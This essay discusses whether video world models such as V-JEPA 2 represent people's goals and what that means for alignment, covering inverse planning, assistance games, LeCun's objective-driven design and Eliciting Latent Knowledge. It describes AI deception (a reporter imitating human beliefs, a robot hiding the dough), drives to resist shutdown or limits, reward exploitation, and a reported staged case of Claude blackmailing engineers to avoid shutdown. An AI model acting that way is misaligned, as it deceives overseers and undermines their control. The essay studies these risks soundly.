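Any reward function is compatible with any policy. Someone who always drinks tea may want tea, or may want coffee but have a planner that produces tea-drinking regardless of the reward function. The second explanation sounds absurd, but the behaviour is consistent with both.

The same problem arises in inverse planning. The agent on a straight track is four steps from object A on its left and four steps from object B on its right. If its goal is A and $\beta = 1$, it steps left with probability about 0.88.

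Now suppose that its goal is B and $\beta = -1$. A negative $\beta$ describes an anti-planner, which tends to choose whatever is worst for its goal. Stepping left costs six steps for an agent heading to B and stepping right costs four, so the probability that the anti-planner steps left is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{4}} \approx 0.88$$

The probabilities match at every point between the two objects, so watching the agent walk to A gives an observer no evidence for one explanation over the other. Swapping the objects, as Woodward did, wouldn't help, because both agents would still tend to end up at A.

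An experimenter could separate this particular pair by putting both objects on the left. The agent that wants A would go left, and the anti-planner with goal B would go right. But there is another anti-planner that no experiment can expose, one whose goal is to stay as far from A as possible. Its costs are the first agent's costs with the sign reversed. Since its $\beta$ is reversed too, the two minus signs cancel, and it behaves like the first agent in every scene anyone could construct. Armstrong and Mindermann state the general version as

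$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, but simplicity doesn't help much to tell an agent's real goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Adding two minus signs makes the program barely longer, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the real one.

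Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the truth. One is that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. Another is that it wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, so it never makes a mistake. A realistic account of a human has to specify hundreds of biases. For example, people offer different prices for the same goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the account would have to include how strongly this affects them when buying chocolate and when buying wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such examples to argue that the absurd explanations are simpler, but they don't prove it. The whole argument also assumes that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

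Training a network to predict video may never favour one of these explanations over the other, because they predict the same frames. The training penalty would be equally low whichever explanation the network encoded, or if it encoded neither. A real network won't necessarily encode an absurd explanation. Training doesn't select explanations by program length, and nobody has shown that networks tend to represent people as anti-planners. But if a network does represent people's goals correctly, something besides accurate prediction must have favoured that representation.

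### What could narrow the goals down

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that three-month-olds expect people to act efficiently, which looks like an early version of such an assumption. An infant who expects people to take short routes to what they want has in effect assumed that $\beta$ is positive, which rules out the anti-planners.

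Acting might be another source of such an assumption. A baby who reaches for a toy it wants has evidence about both its own goal and its own movement, and could suppose that other people work the same way. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* objects that this doesn't explain how infants come to understand their own goals if they experience only light, sound and movement. The objection is good if infants start with nothing but sensations, but weaker if they can feel that they want something.

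Engineers can assume that people are close to rational, as most programs that infer goals from behaviour do, including inverse planning with a positive $\beta$. This works well when people's mistakes are random, because they average out, but badly when the mistakes are systematic. For example, if a man wants to save money but spends his wages every payday, an observer who treats each lapse as a slightly noisy choice will become more confident every month that he doesn't care about saving. False beliefs cause the same trouble. If a man keeps looking for his keys in an empty drawer, an observer may wrongly infer that he wants the drawer itself.

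A more flexible approach is to learn people's biases along with their goals. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, built models that infer someone's preferences, how far ahead they plan and how much they favour immediate rewards. Such a model could infer that the man who spends his wages is impatient. But the designers have to decide which biases to include, and the model can still treat a bias they leave out as a preference. Another method starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit what people do. It needs no list of biases, but it still assumes that people are roughly rational.

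Observers can also ask people what they want. Speech is behaviour too, and an anti-planner could in principle say the opposite of what it wants, so a listener has to assume that people usually tell the truth. That is a much weaker assumption than rationality, and it lets observers learn a lot, because people constantly talk about their goals and often explain their own mistakes. The man with no savings may say that he regrets spending his wages, which nobody could tell from his purchases. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so what people say isn't a perfect guide either.

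## Why does it matter for AI alignment whether a world model represents goals?

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A model that only predicts video doesn't pursue anything, but a program can use its predictions to choose actions. That program needs a way to tell which predicted futures people would want.

### How a robot plans with V-JEPA 2

A program that plans with a world model proposes some actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and scores the results against an objective. It carries out the action with the best score, then repeats the process from the new situation.

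Assran and colleagues built such a planner on V-JEPA 2. The encoder turns the goal picture that a person supplies, such as one of a cup in a new place, into an array of numbers, $z_g$, and the current camera picture into another, $z_k$. For each candidate movement $a$ of the robot's arm, which starts in position $s_k$, the predictor $P$ estimates what the encoding will be afterwards. The score is the distance between that prediction and the goal:

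$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \left\| P(a;\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

The program draws 800 movements at random, keeps the ones with the best (lowest) scores, draws new movements near those, and repeats this for ten rounds. Choosing one movement takes 16 seconds.

The researchers tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the robot training data. They compared it with Octo, which has no world model and learned to map images directly to movements by imitating demonstrations. In one laboratory they also tested a planner built on NVIDIA's Cosmos generator. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded, out of ten per task in each laboratory.

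| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75 | 15 | – | – |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75 | 70 | – | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

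The lead over Octo is large on most tasks, but small differences mean little. For example, the robot placed the cup more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test, by three trials out of 20. The comparison with Cosmos is uneven because Cosmos searched far less thoroughly, since it took four minutes to choose a movement even with only 80 candidates per round.

People did a good deal of the planning. For the task of picking up a cup and placing it, they gave the robot three goal pictures: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of movements. Without the intermediate pictures, the robot would need a longer plan, and as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by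 hand before they found one that worked.

A goal picture can show where the cup should go, but not that its owner would like it washed first.

Newer systems often combine prediction with action. For example, a world action model generates a short future video, or an encoding of one, along with the matching robot movements. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prediction affects the movements by training matched pairs of models that differed in whether the movement-generating part had access to the prediction. Access raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points on a benchmark with unfamiliar lighting, layouts and camera angles, but lowered it by 2 to 4 points on one that resembled the training data.

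They then altered the predictions inside trained models. Mixing in a large amount of noise changed the robot's movements by less than 1 per cent, but swapping the order of the predicted moments cut success by 24 to 32 points in unfamiliar scenes. The predictions therefore influence the robot mainly through the order of events, and the robot seems to make little use of the predictions' exact content.

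Systems of this kind usually have no separate objective that an engineer could inspect or replace. Their aims come from the demonstrations they imitate and the instructions they receive. V-JEPA 2's planner has an explicit objective, written as one line of the program, so it is easier to study how a person's goals could be included in it.

### Correct physics with the wrong goal

Suppose a man mixes bread dough, carries the bowl past the fridge, sets it on a warm radiator and goes out. His household robot, which is supposed to keep the kitchen in order, can leave the bowl there or put it in the fridge. Its world model correctly predicts that the dough will double in size in about an hour on the radiator but hardly rise in the fridge. It also correctly predicts that the robot can carry the bowl without dropping it.

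The robot has seen many people put food in the fridge, and it treats the dough as food that someone forgot to put away. It therefore scores the future with the dough in the fridge higher than the other one, and puts the dough there. The man comes home to a cold lump of dough. Every predicted frame was right, so more training on how dough rises would not have helped him.

A system that attributed goals could have used the fact that the man walked past the fridge. He would have been very unlikely to do that if he wanted the dough kept cold, so inverse planning would make it much more probable that he wanted it warm. This clue would not help a system that has learned only where bowls of food usually end up.

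*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, makes the point that a well-calibrated predictor doesn't correct a badly specified objective. It also calls a prediction error "decision-critical" if it changes something that bears on the safety of the choice, such as which plans are feasible or which one ranks as safest. The definition concerns errors in the world model, but the same idea works for errors about people. Mispredicting the folds in a tea towel doesn't change how the robot ranks the two actions, but misreading the man's aim reverses the ranking.

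### Could an objective refer to what people want?

If a world model already represents what the man wants, engineers might not have to describe it themselves. They could find the representation and make the objective refer to it. In V-JEPA 2's planner, this would mean replacing the distance from a goal picture with a readout $r$:

$$\mathcal{E}(a) = -\,r\big(P(a;\, s_k, z_k)\big)$$

Here $r$ estimates how fully the man has got what he wanted, based on the predicted encoding. Nobody would have to photograph risen dough in advance, and the same objective would work for whatever he wanted the next day.

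In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed "retarget the search", a way to align an AI. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of the right target, such as what the user intends, and the internal process it uses to search for plans, then point the search at that concept. The proposal assumes that the AI has such a concept and a search process that can take different targets.

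A planner like V-JEPA 2's meets the assumption about search because engineers wrote the search. A language model or a world action model may have no separate search to redirect. The assumption about concepts is doubtful for video models because the evidence that they represent people's goals is weak.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues, more optimistically, that being able to read an AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque, because engineers could then define objectives in terms of what is actually happening and not just what the sensors show. One difficulty is that a network may contain several representations that roughly match "what the man wants". These could agree in ordinary kitchens but differ in unusual situations, which a planner that searches widely is likely to reach.

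In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth had earlier explained why it is hard even to say what the objective should refer to. People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than see directly, such as whether another person is happy. Wentworth calls these latent variables in a person's own model of the world. Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. If the person marks down only worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, the AI may learn that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

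The AI should serve the things people care about, not their estimates of those things. But some of these things may not exist. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy. If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, it also adopts their mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not include the things the person cares about.

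Wentworth thinks that at least some human concepts correspond to something that another mind could find. An alien could recognise the pattern that people call "tree", because it can learn about one tree by studying another. Goals may be similar, since knowing what someone wants helps to predict what they will do with flour, an oven and a free afternoon. If so, a good enough video model might learn to represent goals because doing so improves its predictions. This is still a hope about how networks learn, and it needs experimental support.

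The pointers problem adds to the argument that behaviour does not determine goals, because it arises even for a perfectly rational person. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so no choice can reveal how much they care. People care about much more than their actions can show, and an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this task the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

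### Leaving the robot uncertain

Engineers could also avoid giving the robot a fixed objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out this idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call such setups assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, $R$. It depends on a quantity $\theta$ that stands for what the person wants, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Both try to maximise

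$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The robot does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to find out what that is. The person has a reason to teach, and the best way to teach may differ from how they would act alone.

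The dough shows how this changes the robot's choice. Suppose the right action is worth 10 to the man, the wrong one costs him 10, and a message asking what he wants costs him 1 in annoyance. If the robot is 70 per cent sure that he wants the dough in the fridge, putting it there has an expected value of

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$$

while asking first is worth $10 - 1 = 9$. With these numbers, the robot should ask unless it is more than 95 per cent sure.

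But if the robot is 99 per cent sure, it expects 9.8 from using the fridge and doesn't ask, even if it is wrong. An assistance game therefore depends on a model of people whose confidence matches its accuracy. A crude model that gives modest probabilities may serve the man better than a more detailed but overconfident one.

The robot also needs to assume how the man's actions and answers relate to his wishes, because it can't learn this from his behaviour alone. The 2016 paper supports its approach with mathematics and a simple simulated world. It doesn't test whether a model trained on video could supply suitable probabilities about real people.

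### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants AI systems to choose all their actions by planning with a world model. Brown University (2026) quotes him as warning that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous". His slides for that lecture, *World Models* (which share their title with the survey), show a planner with two kinds of objective. A task objective measures how well the predicted outcome fits the task, and guardrail objectives penalise unsafe states on the way there. In symbols, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

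$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the predicted state after step $t$ and $s_T$ is the last one. In slides from an earlier talk, LeCun (2024) summed up the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The contrast is with language models, whose developers train them first and then adjust their behaviour with further training.

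An advantage of this design is that the guardrails affect every choice. But a guardrail can penalise only what the world model represents. An accurate model of physics is enough for a guardrail against touching a hot stove, but a guardrail against spoiling what someone is trying to do would need a representation of that person's goal. LeCun expects people to remain in charge, and in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than their boss but still work on what the boss chooses. This comparison also assumes that the assistants can tell what the boss means.

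The architecture LeCun described in a 2022 paper includes an "intrinsic cost" module, which engineers program by hand and which cannot change afterwards. The module measures the system's discomfort, and the system plans its actions to keep this discomfort low. LeCun suggests the module could include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as feeling good when people nearby are joyful.

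Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that these drives would not make the system safe and that some would make it dangerous. A robot that wants to avoid hunger, meaning a flat battery, has a reason to make sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it. A curious robot has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can explore. Leaving out these drives would not solve the problem, because a robot may need curiosity to learn, and almost any other goal is also easier to reach with more resources and control.

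LeCun's paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at how engineers might build them. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate, for example, whether anyone nearby feels joy or pain. Engineers would train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and put it in the cost module. The planner would search for situations that the network rates highly. One might be a room full of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the robot. Another might be a film of happy people that the robot keeps editing until the network gives it an extremely high rating.

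Both situations are very different from anything the raters saw. Networks often make mistakes on such inputs, and here a planner is searching for them. The readout $r$ would have the same weakness if engineers used it in V-JEPA 2's planner. It might be accurate on ordinary video and still give its highest score to a predicted future in which the man gets nothing he wanted.

In a comment on the post, one reader said the cost module would receive the world model's internal state rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed this might reduce one of the problems but thought it would make the ratings harder to obtain. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of these the internal state represents, and people can't easily tell. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its internal states may change while the cost module stays fixed.

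Another reader suggested training a simple classifier, in effect a probe, to identify human feelings from the activity of a video predictor. Byrnes didn't object, but didn't think it addressed the hard part. Another suggestion was to train separate networks to translate the model's states into text, and to let the world model change slowly enough for the translation and its human readers to keep up.

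*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply by another researcher, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture. It defends the exercise as practice in finding faults in alignment proposals, even if nobody builds the result. The exchange is about a system that did not exist. Byrnes's scenarios are guesses about one possible implementation, but LeCun's design does leave open what the cost module should contain. His newer slides show where the guardrails go, but not how to write one that concerns people's wishes.

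### When a readout learns what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why training a system to translate a model's internal state into text could fail without anyone noticing.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast this footage.

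The obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter uses the predictor's internal activity, and people supply the correct answers for cases simple enough to judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's own representation of the diamond's location into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person who watched the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

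In all the simple cases, what people believe is true, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers. When the camera has a fake picture in front of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 200 of 10,000 examples, training penalises the direct translator for 200 correct answers but not the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

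Christiano and colleagues propose a way of training the reporter and then look for any plausible case in which the method fails, without running experiments. They find it plausible that training would produce an honest reporter, because translating may be the most natural way to answer, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. Their argument therefore shows that good results on checkable questions don't guarantee honest answers to the rest, though how often real networks would go wrong remains unknown.

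The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes later proposals and counterexamples to them. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and the actions. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers without becoming more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

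The problem is probably harder for goals than for diamonds. Suppose researchers want a readout of the goal of the man with the dough, and train it on thousands of kitchen videos labeled by onlookers. The readout may learn to predict what onlookers would say. If most of them would assume that he forgot to put the food away, the readout would give that answer, even if the network had encoded that he passed the fridge and had used this to predict what he did next.

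Researchers can often get physics labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion, because a simulator records where each ball is. They can do the same for animated agents whose goals they have programmed. For real people, the best available source of goal labels is usually the person in the video. Asking that person would avoid onlookers' mistakes, but people can also be wrong about what they want. This difficulty adds to the known limits of probes.

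### What a good model of people makes possible

Representing a goal is different from sharing it. A burglar can work out that a family wants to spend August at the coast and use that knowledge to rob them. V-JEPA 2's planner also separates prediction from goals, since it uses the same predictor for whatever goal image someone gives it. The distinction follows from the design of such a planner, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Even if a robot with this kind of planner had a perfect readout of what a person wants, it would help them only if its objective rewarded fulfilling that want. If the objective penalized it instead, the robot would thwart the person just as skilfully.

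A system that predicts people well can also influence them. If the robot's score depends on the man's approval, and its world model predicts his reactions, the planner will compare ways of getting his approval. One way is to confess about the dough, but throwing it out and letting him think he never made any might score higher. For planners that use video models, this danger is still theoretical.

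Some evidence comes from language models. Fortune (2026) reports that in some test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude attempted to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. Blackmail works only on someone who has something to fear, so the model must have drawn on some knowledge of what the engineers wanted to avoid. Because the scenarios were staged, they can't show how often a deployed system would attempt blackmail.

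The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose views are the subject of the Fortune article, proposes building the core of an AI system as a predictor with no goals. It would make honest predictions about the world, and other systems could be built and checked on top of it. A predictor without goals has no reason of its own to manipulate anyone, but attaching a planner to it adds a goal back. Christiano and colleagues also argue that it can be hard to get honest answers even from a predictor that forecasts its footage perfectly.

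Robots still need to predict what people will do to be safe around them. For example, a robot that can't predict that a child will run after a ball may not avoid the child in time.

### What a bad model can hide

Wang and colleagues warn that realistic-looking video may hide mistakes about causes and physics, and the MindWorldBench results show that it can also hide mistakes about people's minds.

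Suppose a robot puts a hot pan on the floor behind a woman who is washing up. If its world model tends to show people acting on facts they cannot know, it will predict that she steps round the pan, and the plan will look safe, but the real woman will step back into the pan because she doesn't know it is there. This tendency is documented for some generators, but the injury is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's predictions, the plans based on them, the resulting behaviour, and safety over a long deployment. They note that few studies trace the whole chain from prediction to consequences.

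The best-supported danger is that a planner may exploit errors in its own model. A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and a result can look good because the model is wrong about it. Suppose that all the available actions are equally good, and that the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the planner will overestimate its chosen action by more as it considers more actions, by about 2.4 with 80 actions and about 3.2 with 800.

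This follows from the arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on reinforcement learning in which planners favoured actions whose results the model predicted too optimistically. The usual remedies are to plan only a short way ahead, penalise uncertain predictions and restrict the actions. V-JEPA 2's planner already considers only small movements, because large ones are unlike those in its training data, and observes the scene again after each one. In one reaching test, the best-scoring movement was only about half as long as the correct one, but the robot could make up the difference on its next move.

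Looking again helps a robot correct errors about people's goals less than it helps with physical errors. A camera immediately shows a robot that its hand has stopped short of a cup, but it may never show that a man had wanted his dough to rise, especially if he comes home and orders a pizza without explaining why.

An attacker could also introduce errors deliberately. *Agentic World Modeling* treats a security failure as a violation of a law that a world model should respect, and it includes social laws. It also gives an example of a system that engineers could use to test cars and attackers could use to cause accidents. The system, CounterScene, uses a world model to generate dangerous driving situations, and it raised the rate of simulated collisions to 22.7 per cent, from 12.3 per cent with the strongest earlier method.

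### Does this matter while language models lead the field?

A sceptic could accept all of these arguments and still think that research on goals in video models matters little. The most capable AI agents at the end of 2026 rely on language models, while V-JEPA 2 needed three pictures to guide a robot in moving a cup. Language models have also learned a great deal about people from text. On this view, anyone worried about AI systems that misread or manipulate people would do better to study language models.

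Findings about one kind of system may also not apply to the other. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes says he finds most research on aligning language models irrelevant to his work on planners, and expects some of his work to be useless to people who study language models. One reason he gives is that a planner has a world model and a value function in separate, known places, so engineers can intervene on one without affecting the other.

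LeCun rejects the sceptic's premise. In the slides from his April lecture, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. In LeCun and Manyika, he argues that a pure language model produces its answer piece by piece without searching for a good one, and that generating many answers and selecting the best is only a primitive form of search. His argument looks weak as a forecast about AI in general, since he acknowledges in his slides that current systems write code and prove theorems, but it is more convincing about robots. His best examples are clearing a dinner table and learning to drive in 20 hours, the kinds of tasks for which a video world model would be most useful.

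The two fields also overlap more than the sceptic suggests, because agents based on language models have begun to use world models. *False Prophets* (2026) tested text-based models that predict what a command will do to a computer, so that an agent can check the command before running it. The models failed in up to 95 per cent of cases. The researchers designed these cases to expose errors, so the everyday failure rate may be different. Still, an agent that trusted such predictions could approve a destructive command. The pointers problem and the difficulty of getting honest reports don't depend on video either, so progress on them would help with both kinds of system.

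Whether a network like V-JEPA 2 encodes the goals of the people it watches is a narrower question. The answer would matter little for today's chatbots, but a good deal for robots that plan with such networks in people's homes. Companies are working towards such robots. Samsung's researchers, for example, led the study of world action models. Byrnes argues that the order of research matters, because if people learn how to build a capable planner before they learn how to give it acceptable aims, they will be able to build a dangerous system without knowing how to make it safe.
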